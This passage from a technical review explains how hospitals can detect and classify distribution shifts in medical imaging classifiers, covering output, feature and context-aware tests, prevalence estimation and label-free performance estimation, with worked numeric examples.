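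An encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, was particularly effective and sometimes outperformed one trained on the same type of medical image. A hospital could therefore use a publicly available network instead of training its own.

### Where the information is lost

Roschewitz and colleagues explain that a pneumonia classifier concentrates on pneumonia-like features, while a self-supervised encoder also represents characteristics such as sex and scanner. A classifier can still retain some of this information, though. On mammograms, at least 80% of scanner shifts were detected from the density classifier's own features, but only 25% from its predictions. Much of the scanner information was therefore still in the network and was lost in the last step, from features to prediction.

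That step is a weighted sum, so changes in its parts can cancel out. Suppose a network has two features that average 2 and 1 in men, and 1 and 2 in women. If the pneumonia score is the sum of the two, it averages 3 in both sexes. When a hospital goes from an even mix to women only, the first feature's average falls from 1.5 to 1 and the second's rises from 1.5 to 2, but the average score stays at 3. If the scores also have the same distribution in men and women, no test on the scores can detect the change.

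In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), Glocker, Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real classifier trained on CheXpert. They froze the network and trained a new final layer to predict the patient's sex from its features, with an AUC above 0.90. Yet the predictions for "no finding" and for fluid around the lungs showed no obvious pattern by sex. A network trained only on everyday photographs also exceeded 0.90, so features can carry information about sex even if nothing in the training required it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that the features of disease classifiers contain significant information about age, race and sex across several types of medical image.

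A kernel test may still miss information that a specially trained layer can find. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined the four directions in which the CheXpert classifier's features varied most and found no significant difference between men and women in any of them. In a large general-purpose network for chest X-rays, the sexes differed significantly in all four. A kernel test based on distances between images responds mostly to the directions with the most variation, so it could overlook sex in the first network and detect it in the second. The comparison supports self-supervised training only indirectly, because the general-purpose network had also learned from disease labels.

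In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much predictions depend on such information, using 230,697 X-rays and six pretrained networks. A simple classifier could recognise sex from the features with an AUC of 0.942. They then removed the part of the features that predicts sex linearly and retrained classifiers for ten findings, such as an enlarged heart. The average AUC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recognise than sex, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it reduced the average AUC for the ten findings by 0.018.

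Kim and colleagues found that removing information about an attribute generally reduced performance more when the attribute was more strongly associated with the finding. An output test should therefore detect a rise in patients with heart failure more easily than a rise in women. It may also detect a shift in age, since predictions for younger patients in the 2021 study tended towards "no finding". However, Kim and colleagues' method removes only linear information, so a more flexible network could still identify sex afterwards.

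### Consequences for confidence-based outlier detectors

Roschewitz and colleagues did not test outlier detectors, so this is an inference from their results. A confidence-based detector calculates its score from the classifier's predictions. If the predictions have the same distribution in men and women, the scores do too, and the detector flags 5% of the images of each sex. A control chart of average confidence would also stay level.

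The inference applies fully to ODIN when ε is 0, as in the original MNIST experiments. When ε is above 0, ODIN alters the image first, so its score also depends on how the prediction responds to small pixel changes. That response could differ between men and women even if the predictions do not.

The experiment also can't show that the predictions have exactly the same distribution. With 2,000 reference images and 1,000 deployment images, the output test for a two-class classifier raises an alarm only if the gap between the two sets' predictions is at least about 0.057. The share of women changed by only 26 percentage points, so a gap of 0.10 between men's and women's predictions would produce a gap of only 0.026 between the sets, which the test would usually miss.

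A negative output test also does not mean that the classifier works equally well for both sexes. Suppose 4% of patients of each sex have pneumonia, and the classifier detects 80% of cases in men but only 50% in women, with the same false positive rate. If a hospital went from an even mix to women only, sensitivity would fall from 65% to 50%, but the share of patients with a positive result would fall by only 0.6 percentage points.

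### Identifying the type of shift

When the output test does raise an alarm, the hospital still has to find out why. A change of scanner can alter predictions in much the same way as a change in prevalence, but the two need different corrections. The procedure that Roschewitz and colleagues propose has five steps:

1. Run the combined test on the validation and deployment images, and stop if it finds no difference.
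2. Estimate the prevalence in deployment from the classifier's predictions.
3. Resample the validation images, whose diagnoses are known, so that they have the same prevalence.
4. Repeat the kernel test with the adjusted validation set. If the difference has disappeared, report a prevalence shift.
5. If the difference remains, there is a covariate shift, so repeat the output test as well. If the predictions differed before the adjustment but no longer do, report a mixed shift, meaning covariate and prevalence shift together. Otherwise, report a covariate shift only.

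Suppose 200 of 1,000 validation patients have pneumonia, and the classifier gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.1. Of the 200 patients who score 0.6, 120 have pneumonia, as do 80 of the 800 who score 0.1. The classifier therefore gives the higher score to 60% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it.

At a new hospital, 30% of patients get the high score instead of 20%. The average score there is 0.25, but this underestimates the prevalence because the scores were correct for a population with less disease. If X-rays of patients with pneumonia look as they did before, and so do those of patients without it, the new prevalence q must satisfy

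0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.30

which gives q = 0.40.

The procedure uses a method from Wen, Betken and Hang (2024), in *Class Probability Matching with Calibrated Networks for Label Shift Adaptation*, that works for any number of classes and any range of scores. Let p(k | x) be the classifier's probability of class k for image x, and let w_k be the share of class k in deployment divided by its share in validation. The method searches for the values of w that satisfy, for every class y,

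share of y in validation = average over deployment images of p(y | x) / Σ_k w_k p(k | x)

In the example, w is 0.40/0.20 = 2 for pneumonia and 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 for no pneumonia. The average on the right is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.114 = 0.20, which matches the validation prevalence. The method requires calibrated scores. For example, 60% of patients with a score of 0.6 in the validation population must have the disease. Wen and colleagues calibrate the network's outputs using validation data.

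For step 3, the software could keep all 200 validation patients with pneumonia and a random 300 of the others. About 150 of these 500 patients (30%) have the high score, the same share as at the new hospital. If the image features now match the new hospital's too, the procedure reports a prevalence shift. If they still differ, perhaps because the hospital also has a different mix of scanners, it reports a mixed shift.

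### How a scanner can imitate a rise in disease

Now suppose the prevalence is still 20%, but the new hospital's scanner makes healthy lungs look hazier, so 22.5% of patients without pneumonia get the high score. Overall, 30% of patients get the high score, as before, and the estimated prevalence is again 40%. After the adjustment, the predictions match but the features don't, so the procedure classifies this as a mixed shift, although the prevalence has not changed.

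This happens because the invented classifier has only two scores, and a change in prevalence can explain any moderate change in their shares. Real classifiers give a continuous range of scores, and a scanner will often change the distribution of those scores in a way that no mix of validation patients with and without the disease could reproduce. The output test can then find a difference even after the adjustment, and the procedure correctly reports a covariate shift only. But the same rule can cause the opposite mistake. If the prevalence has risen and the scanner has also distorted the predictions, a difference may remain after the adjustment, and the procedure will miss the rise in prevalence.

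Mistaking the hazy scanner's effect for a prevalence shift matters because the usual correction for a prevalence shift multiplies each class probability by its w and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, this raises a score of 0.6 to 0.8. That is right if the prevalence has doubled, because 240 of every 300 patients with the high score then have pneumonia. With the hazy scanner, only 120 of every 300 do, so the score should fall to 0.4.

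Roschewitz and colleagues showed this on PadChest. When they raised the prevalence of pneumonia from 3% to 20%, the correction brought the predicted probabilities back into line with the actual frequencies. But when they raised the share of Philips images from 40% to 90%, the correction made the probabilities much less accurate than they were without it.

### Accuracy of the identification

With 500 deployment images, the procedure correctly identified prevalence shifts in an average of 91% of trials. It correctly identified covariate shifts in an average of 87% of trials, and in more than 80% for each dataset and size of shift, using 250 exams for the mammograms. Combined shifts in sex and prevalence were harder to identify, with an average of 75%. The first version of the paper, from 2024, reported accuracy above 80% for all types of shift.

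False alarm rates were close to 5%, except on mammograms, where they were slightly higher for the output test and therefore for the combined test. The researchers attribute this to the uneven sizes of the density classes in small samples. The standard formula for the output test also assumes independent images, and four mammograms of the same patient are not independent.

When a disease is rare, the 2024 version may have to discard most of its reference images to match the estimated prevalence. Only about 80 of 2,000 PadChest reference images show pneumonia, so for a prevalence of 20% it could keep only about 320 images without pneumonia, which leaves 400 in total. The kernel test in step 4 then has less power, and if it misses a difference between scanners as a result, the procedure wrongly reports only a prevalence shift.

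### Patients or equipment?

Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't separate a change in patients from a change in equipment. It would label both an increase in women and an increase in Philips images "covariate shift", although a hospital would respond to them differently. The hospital could process images from a new scanner to look more like the validation images, but if the proportion of women changed, it would first want to know how well the classifier works for each sex.

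The researchers suggest adding hospital records to the procedure, since counts by sex and by scanner would tell these two shifts apart.

One reviewer asked whether self-supervised features might also miss some attributes. The researchers replied that these features outperformed supervised ones for covariate shifts in every scenario, but this does not rule out such gaps. SimCLR trains a network to give an image and its altered copies similar features, so the network becomes less sensitive to whatever the alterations change. If they change brightness, a scanner that only makes images brighter may be hard to detect. A general encoder might also fail to represent cues as subtle as the signs of patient sex in a retinal photograph.

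## Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19: whether a detected shift means harm

Most of the group tests described so far used fixed collections, from which researchers drew whatever mix of images they wanted to study. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) also followed X-rays in the order a hospital took them. Their data cover 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken from January 2016 to December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system with three sites in Mississauga, Ontario. That period includes the first wave of COVID-19, a change that radiologists could see.

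### Monitoring through the first wave

The monitored classifier gives a probability for each of 14 findings. Kore and colleagues adapted it to the hospital with 10,000 X-rays from the first half of 2016, then compared three monitors:

- The feature monitor summarises each image as 512 numbers, using a network that had learned to reproduce chest X-rays.
- The output monitor uses the classifier's 14 probabilities.
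- The combined monitor joins the two lists.

All three apply a kernel test, so this output monitor differs from the class-by-class output test in the earlier experiments.

To follow the pandemic, the researchers compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one, leaving a 30-day gap between the periods, and moved both periods forward through the data. The combined monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with a delay. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the findings, barely changed throughout.

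The classifier's training images dated from 2016, so COVID-19 was not one of its findings. The AUC measured only how well it recognised the old findings, so a flat AUC doesn't show that the classifier worked well on COVID-19.

This was also only partly a subgroup shift. Hazy patches in both lungs, the typical sign of COVID-19 on an X-ray, had been uncommon before March 2020. At the same time, fewer people came to hospital for other reasons, which changed the mix of patients with familiar conditions. The monitor responded to both changes together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

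Another drawback of comparing two recent periods is that the difference between them shrinks once both fall within the wave, even though the patients still differ from those of 2016. To check whether its validation figures still apply, a hospital needs to compare new images with a fixed validation set.

### Adding young patients, old patients and men

The same researchers simulated subgroup shifts with two samples of 4,000 images each. One had the hospital's usual mix. In the other, they replaced 5% to 50% of the images with images from a single group. The combined monitor detected a 5% replacement with patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when the replacement reached 30%.

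Part of this gap arises because some of the replaced patients already belonged to the group being added. Young adults made up 6% of patients, so a 5% replacement raised their share to 10.7%. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, so a 30% replacement raised their share only to about 73%. The detected increases in share were therefore 4.7 and 11.4 percentage points, a ratio of 2.4, while the replacement rates had a ratio of 6. The rest presumably arises because young adults' X-rays differ more clearly from everyone else's.

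Kore and colleagues had also suspected that rarer groups would be easier to detect, but found the opposite for another attribute. Inpatients (57% of the total) were easier to detect than outpatients (19%).

An increase in the share of men was even harder to detect. The monitor never detected it with 500 images in each sample, but with 4,000 it did when 40% of the images were replaced with images of men. If the hospital started with an even split, this would raise the share of men to 70%.

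Those numbers depend on the encoder. With self-supervised features, Roschewitz and colleagues detected most shifts in patient sex from 250 deployment images and 2,000 reference images, so a hospital with a better encoder might need far fewer images than the Mississauga experiment suggests.

### How long a clinic would wait

The Mississauga data contain about 131 usable X-rays a day. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* reports more, with 23,251 chest X-rays from an emergency department between 1 April and 2 July 2023, or 250 a day. The small clinic in the table is invented.

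| Setting | X-rays a day | Time to collect 500 | Time to collect 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy emergency department | 250 | 2 days | 16 days |
| Mississauga hospitals | 131 | 4 days | 1 month |
| Small clinic | 20 | 25 days | 200 days |

With the Mississauga monitor, the small clinic would wait more than half a year to learn that its share of men had risen from 50% to 70%. By then, the classifier would have processed all 4,000 X-rays.

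Even this assumes that the change happens just as the clinic starts a new sample. If it happens halfway through, the sample shows only half of the increase, and the monitor may miss it until the next sample is complete. Overlapping samples would shorten the delay, but each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

The small clinic could instead test every 500 images and accept that it will detect only large or obvious changes. Kore and colleagues describe a trade-off between how often a hospital tests and how sensitive each test is, and say the choice should depend on how much the classifier affects patient care.

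### Small shifts and harmless ones

With large samples, a monitor can also detect shifts too small to matter. Suppose the classifier is 20 percentage points less accurate on patients aged 18 to 35 than on everyone else. When their share of patients rises from 6% to 10.7%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 points. The monitor detected that increase, but few hospitals would withdraw a classifier over so small a drop.

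*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that detecting a shift does not adequately measure its effect on performance. Investigating an alarm takes staff time, and staff who find nothing wrong several times may stop taking alarms seriously.

The type of shift only roughly indicates how much harm it will do. In experiments on PadChest, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) found that changes in patient demographics affected classifiers less than changes of scanner did, but the demographic effects varied more, which made them harder to predict. Although changes in a hospital's patients are often harmless, the hospital cannot assume that a particular change will be.

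### A change that cannot affect the classifier

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed changes that a monitor could detect but that could not possibly affect the classifier's results. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers, each of which turns an image into 1,024 features, h, and then calculates its outputs as weighted sums:

z = Wh + b

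Here W contains the weights and b is a list of constants. If the researchers add a change δ to the features of every image, and Wδ = 0, then

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b

so every output stays the same. There is plenty of room for such changes. In both classifiers, the features could move in 1,013 independent directions without affecting any of the 18 outputs.

The researchers applied a change of this kind at three strengths to each classifier, which gave six controls. Feature monitoring raised an alarm for all six, while output monitoring raised none. The feature alarms were correct because the features had changed, but every patient would have received the same result as before.

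They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, applying ten types of alteration at three strengths each. The types included blur, rotation, added noise, a blocked-out centre and changes in brightness. Across both classifiers, feature monitoring raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations and output monitoring for 52%. Both monitoring methods had false alarm rates of 3% to 7% on unaltered images.

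Badea and colleagues tested whether a stronger signal meant more damage, which they defined as a rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual diagnoses. They fitted a simple prediction rule to one classifier's results on nine types of alteration, then used it to predict the damage to the other classifier from the tenth type. Always predicting the average damage gave a typical error of 0.0148. Using the change in the average predicted probabilities reduced this to 0.0068, but the two measures of change in the features gave 0.0153 and 0.0164, no better than predicting the average.

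The ranking reversed when damage was measured as loss of AUC. The kernel distance between features then predicted the damage best, while the change in average probabilities did worse than always predicting the average loss. The AUC comparison was exploratory, but it is a reason not to dismiss feature monitoring as only raising alarms about harmless shifts. A hospital has to decide which kind of deterioration to detect before choosing a monitor.

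Feature monitoring also misses some shifts that output monitoring detects. In a further experiment with two other classifiers, the researchers shifted the outputs by the same amount for every image. Output monitoring detected the four largest of the six shifts, which also worsened the Brier score. Feature monitoring detected none of them.

### What the controls prove about a subgroup shift

The 30 alterations were artificial and changed every image without changing the mix of patients, so none of them was a subgroup shift. Badea and colleagues had also required an average AUC of at least 0.75, but kept both original classifiers after measuring 0.733 and 0.714. The two classifiers in the further experiment reached 0.765 and 0.772. Feature monitoring again flagged all six output-preserving controls and output monitoring flagged none, so weak classifiers don't explain that result, but the rankings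 of damage predictors are less secure.

The algebra holds for any classifier whose last step is a weighted sum, so a change in the mix of patients can also change the features without changing the outputs, as in the earlier example where two features cancel out.

In the controls, performance could not change because the same patients received the same results. In a subgroup shift, however, the patients are different, so the classifier may be wrong more often even if the overall distribution of its predictions stays the same, as in the earlier pneumonia example.

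### An alarm as a reason to collect diagnoses

Kore and colleagues accept that an alarm doesn't prove harm, and propose using it to decide when to measure performance directly. If confirmed diagnoses are expensive or arrive late, a hospital can put off a full evaluation until the monitor detects a shift.

For this evaluation, a hospital needs about 250 patients with the disease to estimate a sensitivity of about 0.80 to within five percentage points. If one patient in ten has the disease, the hospital must confirm diagnoses for about 2,500 randomly chosen patients. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing the most informative cases instead, such as those on which several models disagree. A larger share of these images would be difficult, so their raw error rate would be misleading unless the analysis corrected for how they were chosen.

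Dolin and colleagues also propose testing whether correct and incorrect predictions are distributed differently across patients than before. This could detect errors becoming concentrated in one subgroup even if the overall error rate has not changed. A search among large enough subgroups could then find the one where performance fell the most, though they describe this as an open problem when diagnoses are scarce.

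Some hospitals check a sample of diagnoses every month. Kore and colleagues point out that a shift can make such a sample unrepresentative. Suppose a hospital always checks 90 men and 10 women, and the classifier is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The sample gives an error rate of about 9%. If the hospital's patients change to 90% women, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the monthly figure stays at about 9% until someone changes the sample. A shift alarm would therefore be useful even to a hospital that already checks diagnoses.

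If a radiologist reports every X-ray, the reports can provide diagnoses, although the software that extracts them may also become less accurate after a shift. When AI reports "normal" X-rays without a radiologist, there is no radiologist's report to compare with. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays. This could reveal missed cases that would otherwise stay hidden, but the sample would have to be fairly large if missed disease is rare.

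The Mississauga monitor would miss a moderate increase in men at most sample sizes, so a hospital that collected diagnoses only after an alarm would not find out whether that increase had done harm. A small, regular check of diagnoses is therefore worthwhile even with a monitor in place.

### Tests that allow for an expected change

Another way to reduce alarms about harmless shifts is to specify which changes the test should ignore. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a camera that photographs animals. Its night-time images differ from its full collection, which also includes daytime images. The owner doesn't want an alarm every evening, but would want to know about an owl at noon.

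Their test compares images given their context, here the time of day. The null hypothesis is no longer P = Q. It is that, for every context found in deployment, the images have the same distribution as validation images with that context. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside the contexts of some deployment images, for instance a quarter of them.
2. For each of these contexts, calculate a kernel distance between validation and deployment images, giving weight only to images with similar contexts, and average the results.
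3. Train a model to estimate e(c), the probability that an image with context c comes from deployment.
4. Randomly relabel each image as "deployment" with probability e(c), recalculate the distance, and repeat many times to find out how often chance gives a value at least as large.

An ordinary permutation test would ignore context in step 4, so a change in context alone could look like a shift in the images. Relabelling with e(c) keeps the difference in context between the groups the same as in the real data.

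Cobb and Van Looveren tested this on artificial data with two subgroups. As context, the test used a clustering model's estimate of each point's probability of belonging to the first subgroup, without access to the subgroup labels. When only the subgroup shares changed, the false alarm rate stayed at the chosen level. When one subgroup moved or changed its spread, the test detected the change. A simpler method, which selected validation data to match the new mix and then ran an ordinary kernel test, raised too many false alarms and was less likely to detect real changes.

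This avoids unwanted alarms by ignoring the change that defines a subgroup shift. In the retinal example, a test that adjusted for camera type would not raise an alarm when the programme switched to handheld cameras, even though the tool's sensitivity would fall.

The context-aware test is safer when it allows only for attributes whose effect on performance the hospital already knows. The hospital can then reweight its validation results to the new patient mix and use the test to check whether images within each group still look the same. In the emergency department, a test that allowed for age and sex could still flag the missing chest drains, because neither attribute explains their absence.

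Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used a simpler adjustment at a British hospital trust. For each finding, a model used age and sex to predict how often a commercial classifier should return a positive result. A cumulative sum chart then tracked the difference between actual and expected results to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. If older patients became more common, the expected number of positive results would rise, so the additional positives would not be treated as a shift.

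The charts stayed within their limits for most findings. They raised three alarms for one product and one for the other, but the researchers did not correct for running many charts, so some of these alarms may be due to chance.

The same service had an outlier detector, which flagged 78 of 898 X-rays, mostly because of poor positioning, medical devices or other image quality problems. The method set its threshold from the scores of those same X-rays and was designed to flag a little under 10% of them. The count therefore doesn't show whether the hospital's patients had changed, though the flags could help staff improve the images.

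### Estimating performance without diagnoses

A hospital could also try to estimate the classifier's performance from its predictions. If a classifier's confidence is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, compare this with two methods that first adjust for errors in the confidence scores:

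- **Difference of confidences** starts from the validation accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence between validation and deployment.
- **Average threshold confidence** finds the confidence level that the right share of validation images exceed. If validation accuracy is 90%, it chooses the level that 90% of images exceed. The share of deployment images above that level is the estimated accuracy there.

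Flühmann and colleagues apply each method separately to positive and negative predictions because accuracy is often a poor measure of performance in medicine. Suppose a classifier returns 200 positive and 800 negative results, and an estimated 70% of the positives and 95% of the negatives are correct. That gives 140 detected cases and 40 missed ones, so the estimated sensitivity is 140/180, or 0.78.

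They tested the estimates on a simulated subgroup shift. Their classifier learned to detect fluid around the lungs from X-rays, some of which had two white bars added as an artificial mark. In 80% of the training and validation images, the mark was present if the patient had the disease and absent if not. In the other 20%, this was reversed. As reversed images became more common in deployment, performance fell. The estimates fell too, but not far enough. When reversed images became rarer, the estimates were too low.

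The retinal example shows how such an error can arise. Suppose the tool's average confidence is 90% for both types of camera, but it is right on 94% of table-camera images and 84% of handheld ones. If 60% of the validation images come from table cameras, overall accuracy is also 90%, so the confidence scores look calibrated. In a programme with only handheld cameras, average confidence is still 90%, and all three methods may report no change even though accuracy has fallen to 84%.

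Changes in prevalence caused more serious errors. Flühmann and colleagues changed the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 38% to values between 5% and 95%. No method worked well for every performance measure, and they recommend using the estimates together with tests that detect and identify shifts.

Newer methods improve the calibration. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjusted confidence separately for each diagnosis and combined several confidence scores, which reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. But they mainly studied changes in how images are acquired, and calibrating by diagnosis would not correct a difference between two cameras whose images have the same mix of diagnoses.

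Importance weighting reweights validation results, as in the cardiomegaly example, without relying on confidence. It can use the images' features instead of recorded attributes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the method assumes the probability of disease given an image has not changed. In the retinal example, the correct weights are 2.5 for handheld images and 0 for table-camera images, which gives the true sensitivity of 0.75.

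A domain classifier could supply these weights, since it learns which images are more typical of deployment. If it learned that emergency department X-rays lack chest drains, the weighted AUC would move from 0.87 towards the 0.77 measured without drains, even if nobody had recorded which images showed drains. This would require enough emergency department X-rays to train the classifier and enough validation images without drains to measure performance on them.

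Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They note that few other reports describe practical experience with monitoring in routine use.
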